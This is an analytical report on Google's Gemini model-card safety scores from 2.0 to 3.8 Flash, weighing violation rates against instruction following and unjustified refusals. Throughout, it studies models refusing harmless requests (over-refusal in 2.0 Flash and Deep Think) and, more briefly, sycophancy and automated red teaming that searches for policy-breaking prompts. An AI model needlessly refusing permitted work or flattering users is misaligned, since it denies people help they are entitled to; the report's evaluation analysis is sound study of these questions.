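The March model's text and image scores each moved by 3.4 points, in opposite directions, although neither the model nor the comparison had changed. Its gain in instruction following shrank by about two thirds. A 3.4-point shift is nearly as large as the 2.5 Flash preview's entire text regression, and it is most of the 4.6-point gap between the preview and the GA version. The doubling of the text regression is real if Google rescored both versions, but it could be largely an effect of the test if Google copied the preview's old figures.

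This doubt applies less to the GA version's 8.7-point rise, because Google reports it as a current result relative to 2.0 Flash. The rise still depends on the prompts and grader Google was using in June.

Violations fall in the Pro table and rise in the Flash table, but the tables do not contradict each other because Google compared 2.5 Pro with a model from two generations earlier and 2.5 Flash with its immediate predecessor. It probably skipped a generation for Pro because, as Google DeepMind notes, Gemini 2.0 Pro was only released as an experimental model. Google still lists over-refusal as a main safety limitation in both Pro model cards, so at least in the spring of 2025 it did not consider the problem solved across the 2.5 family.

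### How much of the instruction-following gain is fewer refusals?

The 33.5-point gain in instruction following is much larger than any of the rises in violations. It strongly supports Google's account if most of it comes from the model making fewer needless refusals, but it is weak evidence about refusals if it mostly reflects other improvements, such as keeping to a requested format or length.

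Deep Think sometimes refuses harmless requests, and Google classifies these over-refusals as "instruction following losses" in the model's card. This suggests that the instruction following score depends at least partly on over-refusal, but Google does not say how much.

Suppose, in the two-error model, that 2.0 Flash refused 40% of allowed prompts and broke the rules on 5% of forbidden ones, and that the whole gain of 33.5 points came from fewer refusals. Over-refusals would then fall to 6.5% while violations rose to 13.7%. The distance d, which measures how well a model tells allowed prompts from forbidden ones, would rise from 1.9 to 2.6, so the model would have become both more permissive and better at judging prompts. If the whole gain came from fewer refusals, d would rise for any starting violation rate between about 2% and 89%, whatever the starting over-refusal rate.

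Now suppose that only a third of the gain, about 11 points, came from fewer refusals, and that over-refusals fell from 20% to 9%. With the same rise in violations, d would fall from 2.5 to 2.4, which would mean that the model had lowered its threshold without getting better at telling which prompts to refuse.

These calculations assume that the two scores came from one set of prompts, which they probably did not. But the calculations suggest that the instruction-following score would be decisive if Google split it into refusals and other failures.

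Most of the gain in instruction following also came with the preview. From 2.0 Flash to the preview, instruction following rose 30.1 points and text violations rose 4.1. From the preview to the GA version, instruction following rose another 3.4 points, while violations rose 4.6 points on text and 3.3 on images. If the two columns are comparable, text violations rose more than instruction following between the preview and the GA version. Correcting excessive refusals is therefore a plausible explanation for the preview's rise in violations, but a weaker one for the later rise.

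### Google's defence of the scores

Google expects automated safety results to vary, so its staff review flagged content for egregious or dangerous material. According to Google, this manual review found that the drops in its safety scores were "overwhelmingly" of two kinds. Some were false positives, where the autorater had wrongly marked acceptable replies as violations. The others were "not egregious" and came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, usually for creative work such as historical fiction.

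A model that writes a suggestive scene when a novelist asks for one is less worrying than a model that inserts one into a child's bedtime story. If Google's description is accurate, 2.5 Flash mostly did what users explicitly asked and rarely produced forbidden material unprompted, which also fits the rise in instruction following.

False positives are another plausible cause. The autorater will rarely flag a refusal by mistake, because a refusal contains little to flag. When a model answers more borderline prompts, the autorater has more text to flag by mistake, so the measured violation rate can rise even if all the new answers are acceptable.

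But false positives among the new answers could explain the whole increase only if the autorater were very poor. Suppose a test has 1,000 text prompts, and 2.5 Flash gives acceptable answers to 200 that 2.0 Flash refused. An increase of 8.7 points is 87 more flagged replies, so the autorater would have to wrongly flag 87 of the 200 new answers, or 44%. If there were 400 new answers, it would have to wrongly flag 22%. Google doesn't claim that all the losses were false positives, and it doesn't say what share were.

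The main gap in the defence is the share of losses that were false positives. Google's sentence is true whether that share is 95% or 5%. At 95% the regression nearly disappears, but at 5% almost all of it consists of real violations that Google considers mild.

"Not egregious" is also a judgment about severity, and Google does not define it in the card. Its safety policies list hate speech and sexually explicit content without a separate category for mild cases. Google may be right that a villain's speech in a historical novel does little harm. But if the grader was correct, the reply still counts as a violation under Google's own method, and Google concedes that the model produced some of these. "Overwhelmingly" also allows for some replies that were neither mild nor grader mistakes. If these made up 3% of the 87 additional flagged replies in the imagined test, there would be two or three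 of them. How much they matter depends on their content, which Google does not describe.

The review of flagged content that Google describes could lower the violation count but not raise it, because people who read only flagged replies don't see the violations that the automated grader missed. Google acknowledges that its automated evaluations also produce these false negatives. If 2.5 Flash writes more borderline material than 2.0 Flash, the grader probably misses more of its violations too.

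### What would settle it

The effect of false positives depends on whether they make up the same share of flagged replies for both models. Suppose the autorater flagged 5% of replies from 2.0 Flash and 13.7% of those from 2.5 Flash, and that 60% of each model's flagged replies were actually acceptable. The real violation rates would be 2% and about 5.5%. The gap would shrink from 8.7 points to 3.5, but the new model's rate would still be 2.7 times the old one's. If instead only 20% of the old model's flagged replies were acceptable, its real rate would be 4%, and the increase would be just 1.5 points. To measure the real increase, Google would therefore have to review both models' replies in the same way, and it mentions no such review of 2.0 Flash.

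An outsider could check the defence if Google published:

- the violation rates of both models, with the number of prompts under each policy;
- the number of flagged replies that reviewers read, and how they chose them;
- the reviewers' verdicts on both models, split into false positives, mild violations and serious ones;
- a definition of "egregious", with examples on either side of the line;
- the results of a similar review of replies that the autorater had passed.

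Reviewers should also not know which model wrote each reply, since a reviewer who expects the new model's violations to be harmless may judge them more leniently. Google could publish all of these except the examples without revealing any prompts. Publishing the first item alone would remove much of the uncertainty about how serious the regression was.

Google supports its account with separate held-out tests, in which it found 2.5 Flash about as safe as 2.0 Flash. Those tests do not explain why the automated scores differ so much.

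### Flash-Lite gained as much without the image regression

The smallest 2.5 model is a useful comparison because it gained almost as much in instruction following. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) compares it with 2.0 Flash-Lite both with "thinking", where the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and without.

| Difference from 2.0 Flash-Lite | Non-thinking | Thinking |
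|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| Multilingual safety | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Image-to-text safety | −0.4 | −5.6 |
| Tone | +6.2 | +9.9 |
| Instruction following | +29.7 | +32.0 |

Without thinking, Flash-Lite gained 29.7 points in instruction following, while its text violations rose by 1.2 points and its image violations hardly changed. With thinking, its image violations fell by 5.6 points, whereas those of 2.5 Flash GA rose by 12.9. A large gain in instruction following therefore does not have to bring more image violations, so a greater willingness to follow instructions is not enough to explain the increase in 2.5 Flash.

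Each model's baseline is its own predecessor. If 2.0 Flash-Lite handled images much worse than 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite had more room to improve and could still break the rules more often than 2.5 Flash. Without the underlying rates, nobody outside Google can tell which 2.5 model is safer on images.

The thinking setting also makes the 2.5 Flash scores harder to interpret. Turning thinking on raised Flash-Lite's text violations by 2.5 points and lowered its image violations by 5.2 points. Developers can also turn thinking on or off in 2.5 Flash, but Google does not say in its safety table which setting it tested. The scores for 2.5 Flash could have been noticeably different with the other setting.

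Google defends the Flash-Lite scores with the same two sentences about its manual review that it had used for 2.5 Flash a month earlier. These sentences give no detail about either model's regressions, which differ considerably, since Flash-Lite had none on images. The reviewers may well have found the same pattern in both models.

### Deep Think made the opposite trade

The scores moved in the other direction with Deep Think in August 2025. Compared with 2.5 Pro, text violations fell by 16.3 points and instruction following fell by 9.9. Google wrote that the model's main content safety limitation was that it sometimes refused harmless requests. Violations on images rose by 2.1 points, which Google again labelled "non egregious", this time without describing any manual review.

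Deep Think's text safety results are roughly what a higher threshold for answering would produce. They make the trade-off in 2.5 Flash easier to believe, since a model from the same family showed it in reverse. But Google took Deep Think's capability benchmark scores from the Gemini app. If it took the safety scores from there too, the app's filters and instructions may have prevented some of the violations, and the model itself may have changed less than the scores suggest.

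## Google's red teaming and held-out safety tests

Google's automated scores for 2.5 Flash regressed, rising 8.7 points on text and 12.9 on images, but Google's two other kinds of test showed no similar regression. In automated red teaming, other models search for prompts that make the target model fail. In assurance evaluations, staff outside the development team test the model with prompts its developers never see.

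### How automated red teaming works

The Gemini Team describes automated red teaming as a game between attackers and a target. The attackers are Gemini models instructed to elicit a particular failure, such as a reply that breaks a safety policy or an unhelpful one. An attacker writes a prompt in ordinary language, the target replies, and judge models score the reply. The judges are also Gemini models, some of them fine-tuned for the task. The score is the attacker's reward, so over many rounds the attackers get better at causing these failures.

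The attackers can't look inside the target, so they rely on natural-language prompts, as a user would. Google gives them starting points such as policy guidelines, trending topics and past escalations. Policy experts supply some of the guidelines, and Gemini writes others for people to review.

This process finds thousands of examples an hour, and Google uses the failures to build new tests and training data. That is a good way to repair a model, but it makes the test results harder to interpret, because a model trained on earlier failures may resist familiar attacks better than new ones.

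### The results

| Model | Helpfulness violations | Dangerous-content violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |

From 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, dangerous-content violations rose by 1.7 points and helpfulness violations fell by 1.5. Google doesn't say how many attacks it ran. If it ran 1,000 independent attacks of each kind on each model, chance alone could easily produce either change, but with 10,000 it probably would not.

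These are actual rates, unlike the safety scores in the model card, and they cover both kinds of error. If helpfulness violations are a proxy for over-refusals, the distance d in the two-error model is about 2.1 for both 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. On dangerous content, 2.5 Flash therefore looks slightly more permissive than 2.0 Flash but hardly any better at telling allowed prompts from forbidden ones. The bigger improvement came between 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, when both error rates fell and d rose from about 1.6 to 2.1.

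This calculation is rough, because an unhelpful reply need not be a refusal. The helpfulness figures also fit poorly with Google's statement that the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests, since the attackers found fewer helpfulness failures in 2.0 Flash than in 1.5 Flash. Perhaps most of these failures were not refusals, or the attackers rarely tried the harmless questions that 2.0 Flash refused. Either way, the fall to 6.6% is weak evidence that 2.5 Flash refuses fewer harmless requests.

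### Why these are not rates in ordinary use

The 26.9% rate comes from tests in which models that earn a reward for each success try to make 2.5 Flash fail. Most users never try to do this, so the rate does not mean that a quarter of conversations with 2.5 Flash contain dangerous instructions. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, an account of Google DeepMind's testing methods. They write that most of the company's safety evaluations put the model under some stress, while a few measured how often it behaved unsafely in anticipated use.

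The result also depends on how testers count repeated attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 prompts from an earlier study and collected 50 replies to each from Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. They used a setting that makes replies more random. Their grader judged at least one reply harmful for 83% of the prompts. The earlier study had collected one reply per prompt and reported 31% for the same model. The graders and settings differed somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from collecting 50 replies per prompt instead of one.

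Google does not say whether its 26.9% is a share of replies, conversations or goals that the attackers eventually reached. The attackers also adapt to each target, so the models don't all receive the same prompts. A comparison between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash is fair only if Google gave the attackers similar resources against both and counted successes the same way.

### Assurance evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues distinguish development evaluations, which developers use to check how the latest version of a model is doing, from assurance evaluations, which inform the decision to release it. Google hides the assurance prompts from the developers for two reasons. If test prompts get into the training data, the model may do well only because it has seen them. Even without such contamination, developers who keep adjusting a model to improve a particular score may raise the score without making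 the model safer, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

For 2.5 Flash, the developers received only high-level findings. According to Google's model card, the Responsibility and Safety Council, Google DeepMind's internal governance body, reviewed the assurance data and made the release decisions.

The evaluators were independent of the development team but not of Google. The Gemini Team wrote in June 2025 that Google had not carried out external safety testing on any Flash model, because it focuses such testing on its most capable models. Outside groups did test an early version of 2.5 Pro.

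### What the held-out tests found

In the model card, Google reports that 2.5 Flash had "similar safety performance" to 2.0 Flash on its content policies, including child safety. The Gemini Team covers 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash together in the technical report and adds several findings:

- On child safety, the 2.5 models met or improved on the thresholds that Google requires for launch.
- On content policies, they had lower violation rates than the 1.5 and 2.0 families "in most modalities", meaning most types of input.
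- Prompts with images had a relatively higher violation rate than other inputs, though Google calls the overall rates low.
- Violation rates were slightly higher when the model's reasoning was visible, presumably because the reasoning can contain material that the final answer leaves out.

These are trends without figures. Google also keeps updating the prompts, which it says makes strict comparisons between model families difficult.

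"Similar" in the card and "lower" in the technical report can both be true, since 2.5 Pro may account for much of the family's improvement. "Most modalities" also allows for an exception, most likely images, which were a weak point in both the held-out tests and the automated scores. But the Gemini Team compares images with other inputs to the same models and does not say whether the image rate rose from 2.0 to 2.5.

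In one assurance test, evaluators show the model a picture of a person and ask something the picture can't answer, such as the person's level of education. Google wants the model to decline to guess. The 2.0 and 2.5 models guessed less often than the 1.5 models, so Google did not reduce every kind of refusal. However, the models were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin than about those with darker skin.

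### Do the tests contradict each other?

Overfitting is the usual cause of a gap between development tests and hidden ones, but it doesn't easily explain this gap. Developers can tune a model to the tests they see, so it should look better on those than on hidden tests. 2.5 Flash looked worse on the development tests. Overfitting could still produce that pattern if Google had tuned 2.0 Flash more closely to the development prompts than it tuned 2.5 Flash, but there is no evidence that it did.

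Different prompts are a more promising explanation. The published red-teaming figures cover only dangerous content, such as instructions for causing harm. Google's manual review traced the regressions in the automated tests mainly to explicit requests for sexual or hateful material, and the Gemini Team says it observed no increase in violations outside those contexts. The rise of only 1.7 points on dangerous content supports that claim. But it doesn't show that the larger regression was harmless, because the figures leave out the sexual and hateful content where Google mainly found it. Google also gives no separate red-teaming figures for prompts with images, so the results do little to explain the rise of 12.9 points.

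The mix of prompts could also hide a large change in the assurance tests. Suppose hate speech and sexual content make up a third of the automated text test, and violations rose only there. Violations on those prompts would have to rise by about 26 points to produce the overall rise of 8.7 points. If the same two policies made up only 5% of a held-out assurance set, the same rise on those prompts would add just 1.3 points to the total. Google could reasonably call that "similar", even though the model produced such material much more often when prompted for it.

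### Could the judge be wrong?

Judge error could also create a difference between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash in the automated scores that human graders would not find. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result of a test as

measured rate = c × v + f × (1 − v)

where v is the true violation rate, c is the share of violations that the judge catches, and f is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. If c or f differs between two models, their measured rates can differ even when their true rates are equal.

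Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true violation rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The measured rate is 46% for one model if the judge catches 76% of its violations and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable replies. It is 60% for the other if those figures are 90% and 30%. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it treats two models alike.

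Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which automated judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for a harmful reply, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Automated judges could make a similar mistake if 2.5 Flash gives harmless advice in response to alarming questions that 2.0 Flash refused.

Autorater error could explain the whole rise on text, though, only if the autorater wrongly flagged a large share of the new answers. It also explains less of the disagreement if the assurance tests used a similar autorater, which would tend to make the same mistakes. Google does not say who or what graded the held-out replies from 2.5 Flash. Weidinger and colleagues report that Google's teams used automated classifiers to keep up with the volume of evaluations when testing Gemini Ultra, an earlier model. If people graded the 2.5 Flash replies,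 their results would be a useful check on the autorater.

### Borderline content and coarse results

The tests may also disagree because 2.5 Flash changed mostly on borderline content. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that the earlier study had classed as harmful under OpenAI's rules. Answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answered all ten would have a violation rate of 10% if the grader allowed the borderline answers and 80% if it did not.

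A hateful speech for a villain in a historical novel is a similar case. If the automated test counts it as a violation but the assurance graders allow it for its artistic purpose, 2.5 Flash could look much worse on the automated test and unchanged in the assurance evaluation. This explanation fits what Google found in its manual review. If it is right, the assurance result would do little to reassure anyone who thinks Google should hold the model to its written policies on such content.

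Finally, the assurance results may be too coarse to show a moderate rise in violations, because a model can get worse and still pass a launch threshold. If the limit were 5%, for example, a model whose violation rate rose from 1% to 4% would pass both times. This objection applies to the child safety thresholds, but less directly to the card's finding of "similar" performance, which came from comparing 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash.

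Even a direct comparison can miss a change if violations are rare. A rise of 8.7 points from a base of 10% would usually be detectable in a test of a few hundred prompts. But Google says violation rates on its held-out tests were low. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2% on a set of 1,000 prompts, the increase would fall just within the range chance could produce, and Google could honestly report no clear difference.

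Google has since continued to publish red-teaming verdicts without figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports the results from outside the development team under the heading of human red teaming. The specialist teams found "similar or improved" content safety compared with Gemini 3 Flash, and none of the three automated violation scores got worse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card published in September, again reports "similar or improved" safety, compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the automated score for violations across several languages had risen by 5.4 points. The human testers may have been right that the model was no less safe overall, or they may have tested too little in other languages to notice a problem. Neither card includes violation rates from the human tests or any figures from automated red teaming, so readers can't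 tell which explanation is right.

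## The same scores for earlier and later Gemini models

In the June 2025 model card, Google compared 2.5 Flash only with 2.0 Flash, which it thought refused too much. An increase in violations is less worrying if it is only relative to an overcautious model, rather than to all earlier models. In the technical report, the Gemini Team compared both models with an older one, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google has also published similar scores for every main Flash model since, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

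### Measured against Gemini 1.5

The technical report gives these differences in percentage points, relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash for the first three models and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Violations, English text | Violations, other languages | Violations, prompts with images | Tone | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash-Lite | −14.3 | −7.3 | +4.6 | +8.4 | −19.7 |
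| 2.0 Flash | −12.7 | −7.8 | +5.2 | +1.5 | −13.2 |
| 2.5 Flash | −8.2 | +1.1 | +6.4 | +7.9 | +13.6 |
| 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +18.4 | +14.8 |

Google uses arrows where this table uses plus and minus signs. Google explains in its caption that a down arrow means fewer violations and an up arrow means better tone or instruction following, but it does not explain what an up arrow means for violations. In the PDF of 17 June 2025, the Gemini Team adds the note "No egregious losses reported" to each violation figure with an up arrow, so these figures must be increases.

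On English text, 2.0 Flash had 12.7 points fewer violations than 1.5 Flash, and 2.5 Flash had 4.5 points more than 2.0 Flash, reversing about a third of that drop. Instruction following fell 13.2 points from 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, then rose with 2.5 Flash to 13.6 points above 1.5 Flash. Google's account fits these figures well. The 2.0 models look overcautious, and 2.5 Flash beats 1.5 Flash on both scores, which a model could not do just by refusing less. 2.0 Flash-Lite had the fewest text violations and the worst instruction following, as expected if it refused the most.

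The scores for other languages and for images support Google less. In other languages, 2.0 Flash improved on 1.5 Flash, but 2.5 Flash did slightly worse than 1.5 Flash. On images, 2.0 Flash already had more violations than 1.5 Flash, even though it followed instructions less well, and 2.5 Flash did slightly worse still. If 2.0 Flash was refusing too much, its refusals did not prevent a rise in image violations. 2.5 Flash was therefore safer than the 1.5 generation only on English text.

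Since no rate can be negative, 1.5 Flash must have broken the rules on at least 14.3% of the English prompts, 2.0 Flash on at least 1.6% and 2.5 Flash on at least 6.1%.

### From 2.0 to 2.5 by subtraction

2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash have the same baseline here, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels it and leaves the change between them. On text, for example, −8.2 minus −12.7 is +4.5. Rounding can put these results off by at most 0.1 points. The model card reports the same comparison directly, with quite different results:

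| Change from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | Implied by the technical report | Model card, GA version |
|---|---|---|
| Text violations | +4.5 | +8.7 |
| Violations in other languages | +8.9 | +1.55 |
| Image violations | +1.2 | +12.9 |
| Tone | +6.4 | +12.7 |
| Instruction following | +26.8 | +33.5 |

The text regression in the card is about twice the implied one, and the image regression is more than ten times the implied one. But violations in other languages rose much less in the card than implied.

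Google would attribute the discrepancies to revised tests. The Gemini Team notes that Google had recently updated the two text tests "for enhanced safety coverage", so the results can't be compared with those in earlier cards. Google gives a similar warning in the card, which it updated on 26 June, nine days after the date on the report. However, the Gemini Team's note covers only the text tests, and the largest discrepancy is on images. Google had also reported an image regression of 9.6 points for the preview by early May, so the implied 1.2 points came between two much larger figures. It is more likely that the card and the report used different image tests than that Google changed one test and then changed it back.

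A different mix of prompts could easily produce a gap this large. Suppose 2.5 Flash breaks the rules 40 percentage points more often than 2.0 Flash when a prompt with an image asks for sexual or hateful fiction, and equally often on everything else. The overall rise would be 1.2 points if such requests made up 3% of the test, and almost 13 points if they made up 32%.

A stricter autorater is a weaker explanation. If the grader flags the same share c of violations and f of acceptable replies for both models, the formula for judge error reduces to

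measured difference = (c − f) × true difference

To turn a rise of 1.2 points into one of 12.9 on the same replies, Google would have had to make c − f almost 11 times larger. Since c − f can't exceed 1, it could have been no more than about 0.09 before, so the earlier grader could barely have told violations from acceptable replies. On text, c − f would only have to double, which is possible. But the figures for other languages would require the grader to have become much worse, so no single change to the grader fits all three results.

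Google may also have tested different versions or settings of 2.5 Flash. The Gemini Team does not say whether it scored the preview or the GA version, or whether thinking was on. The implied text change of 4.5 points is close to the 4.1 points Google reported for the preview, but the image and multilingual figures do not match the preview either.

The scores for 2.5 Pro also changed between reports. Google's May model card put that month's preview 8.6 points below 1.5 Pro on text violations and 2.8 points below on image violations. The June technical report, using the same baseline, put a newer version of 2.5 Pro only 0.9 points below on text and 1.8 points above on images. The newer version may have been less strict than the preview, the updated tests may have found violations that the old ones missed, or both.

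The direction of change for 2.5 Flash is more reliable than the amount. In both documents, 2.5 Flash has more violations than 2.0 Flash on text, on images and in other languages, and it follows instructions far better. But the regressions given as 8.7 and 12.9 points in one document are 4.5 and 1.2 points by the figures implied in Google's technical report.

### When "instruction following" became "unjustified refusals"

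In later model cards, Google replaced the instruction-following score with one called "unjustified refusals". It still used the old name for Deep Think in August 2025. By November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) used the new one, described as the "model's ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe".

This is potentially a big improvement, because the new score should measure needless refusals directly.

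Google made the change confusingly, though. It describes the score as measuring an ability, which suggests that higher is better, while the name suggests the opposite. A footnote in the same card still explains how to read "instruction following", which is no longer in the table. Gemini 3 Pro's score is +3.7, labeled "non-egregious", which is a label Google uses for regressions, so the model must have refused more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), published in July, finally marks the score "Lower is better". Its table heading also identifies the differences as percentage points, which Google had not done in the 2025 cards.

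It is unclear whether Google changed the test or only its name. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google says it has reordered the scores since earlier versions of the 2.5 Flash-Lite card, but the types of evaluation "have remained the same". If this is the old test under a new name, the 33.5-point gain in instruction following for 2.5 Flash was mostly a fall in needless refusals, which would be strong evidence for Google. But following instructions and answering borderline prompts are different measures, and a leftover footnote elsewhere in the table suggests that Google did not edit the notes very carefully. The two scores therefore can't safely be treated as one series.

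### The scores from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares the model with 2.5 Flash, and each later Flash card compares the new model with the one before it. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is the August card in a series published from May to September 2026.

| Model and date | Compared with | Text | Other languages | Images | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
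| 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

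Lower scores are better in every column except tone. Google DeepMind also changed the meaning of tone slightly, from the tone of the model's refusals in earlier cards to the tone of its responses in the 3.8 Flash card.

Google's summaries are more favorable than its scores. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor on safety and tone and that unjustified refusals stayed low. But violations rose slightly in other languages and by 3.1 points on images, and unjustified refusals also rose. Google uses nearly the same sentence about *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*. A reader can't tell from that sentence alone whether all the scores improved or only the largest one did.

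Google DeepMind's index of model cards dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarised its scores for safety, tone and refusals as "number is better". Taken literally, that means Argon broke the rules less often and refused less often without good reason. But he doesn't say by how much, and he complains that in its separate safety report Google switched the comparison model between 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro so that Argon always won. His clearest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users, rather than content safety. The scores can't be used to extend the Flash series because the model they improve on is unspecified.

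### Adding up the Flash scores

Because each Flash model has the previous one as its baseline, it is tempting to add up the changes. For text the sum through 3.6 Flash is

8.7 − 3.1 − 3.9 − 1.35 = +0.35

On this arithmetic, 3.6 Flash is almost back at the level of 2.0 Flash. The later cards allow the sum to continue, and the other scores can be added in the same way:

| Running sum up to | Text, from 2.0 Flash | Other languages, from 2.0 Flash | Images, from 2.0 Flash | Unjustified refusals, from 2.5 Flash |
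|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | 0 |
| 3 Flash | +5.6 | +1.65 | +10.6 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash | +1.7 | −0.95 | +10.6 | −9.6 |
| 3.6 Flash | +0.35 | −6.40 | +10.6 | −9.35 |
| 3.7 Flash | +1.52 | −6.88 | +10.6 | −8.51 |
| 3.8 Flash | +1.12 | −1.48 | +10.6 | −7.41 |

It isn't safe to conclude that text violations had fallen almost back to their earlier level by July 2026, or that image violations had stayed almost as high as ever, though both seem to be the case.

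The main problem is that Google says in each of these cards that it has improved the tests and that the results are not directly comparable with earlier cards. Adding the differences works only if each model in the middle has the same score both times it appears. 2.5 Flash appears as the new model on the June 2025 test and as the old model on the December 2025 test. If it scored 14% on the first and 8% on the second, 6 points of the sum would come only from the change of test. Google does not publish either rate, so nobody outside the company can correct this error.

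The error could be much larger than the result. When Google revised its tests in spring 2025, the reported gap between the same two Pro models changed by 3.4 points on text. If each of the three comparisons after 2.5 Flash were independently off by that much, the sum for 3.6 Flash would typically be off by about 6 points. A remainder of 0.35 points would then be consistent with a full recovery, or with a regression or improvement of 5 points.

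The sums depend just as much on the starting figure. If the changes from 2.0 to 2.5 Flash are those implied by the technical report instead of those on the model card, the sums for 3.8 Flash become about −3.1 on text, +5.9 in other languages and −1.1 on images. All three change sign, so text and images would have more than recovered, while other languages would show a regression.

Even a consistent test would leave some doubt, because the total score can return to its old level while one kind of violation remains more common. Suppose the rise with 2.5 Flash came entirely from hateful and sexual fiction, as Google's manual review largely suggests, and the later falls came entirely from better medical advice. The total text score would recover, but the models would still write as much hateful and sexual fiction as 2.5 Flash did. Google does not break the scores down by policy, so readers can't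 rule this out from the model cards.

### Four zeros in a row

Google also reported no change in image scores for four Flash models in a row. Exact ties should be rare if the models still broke the rules fairly often. For example, two models that each broke them on about 10% of 1,000 independent prompts would get the same count only about 3% of the time. Ties are more common when both models get the same prompts, but four in a row would still be surprising.

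One explanation is that the newer Flash models break the rules on so few of the image prompts that their rates have almost no room to fall. In that case, 3 Flash's rate was already near zero in December 2025, and 2.5 Flash's rate, which was 2.3 points higher, was only about 2.3% on that test. But 2.5 Flash's rate on the June test was at least 12.9%, so the newer test would have to be far easier, or its grader far more lenient. The apparent regression of 10.6 points would then come entirely from the change in tests, and the cards would provide little evidence of whether the newer models handle June's harder prompts any better.

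It is also possible that the image test is very small, or that Google carried an old result forward.

### A moved threshold or better discrimination

The individual comparisons are more useful than their sum, because within each card Google presumably scored both models on the same test. The most informative is between 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash. 3 Flash had fewer violations on text and images, almost no change in violations in other languages, and 10.4 points fewer unjustified refusals. Moving the refusal threshold can't reduce both violations and unjustified refusals, so whatever the starting rates were, 3 Flash must have been better at telling allowed prompts from forbidden ones, at least on Google's test.

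If the new score is the share of borderline prompts that a model wrongly refuses, 2.5 Flash must have refused at least 10.4% of them, since 3 Flash's rate can't be below zero. Over-refusal therefore remained in 2.5 Flash even after Google loosened it. But 3 Flash also shows that Google could cut needless refusals further without accepting more violations. The additional violations in 2.5 Flash were therefore not an unavoidable result of making it more helpful, or at least were no longer unavoidable by December. 3 Flash builds on Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model than Google had in the spring, which may explain the improvement.

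Gemini 3 Pro looks more like a model with a stricter threshold, since text violations fell by 10.4 points and unjustified refusals rose by 3.7. Whether it also became better at judging prompts depends on rates that Google did not publish. For example, if 2.5 Pro broke the rules on 20% of the text prompts and wrongly refused 5% of the borderline ones, the distance d between allowed and forbidden prompts rises from about 2.5 to 2.7, but if it wrongly refused only 1%, d falls from about 3.2 to 3.0. On images, the model did worse while refusing more, which a stricter threshold does not explain.

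Google listed over-refusal as a main safety limitation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3 Pro, it instead lists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and worse behaviour in long conversations. This change is consistent with Google thinking it had largely fixed over-refusal and turning its attention back to violations.

The Flash models after that became slightly more cautious. 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash had fewer violations on text and in other languages, while unjustified refusals rose by about one point in total over the two releases. That rise is small enough, and the improvement in other languages large enough, to suggest that the models also got somewhat better at telling harmful prompts from acceptable ones. 3.7 Flash did slightly worse on both text violations and unjustified refusals. 3.8 Flash's unjustified refusals rose again, and its violations in other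 languages rose by 5.4 points, so it may have become worse at judging prompts outside English.

Most of these changes are small enough to be noise. But unjustified refusals rose in all four cards, by about 3 points in total. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, all four would be rises one time in 16. Google says in the 3.6 Flash card that it strengthened safeguards against help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also trained the model to "minimize refusals for beneficial uses". The stronger safeguards may still have led it to refuse a few more harmless requests. If the rise is real, it has reversed less than a third of 3 Flash's improvement on refusals, and the models are still far less cautious than Gemini 2.0, whose caution Google criticised.

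## Independent tests with fixed sets of prompts

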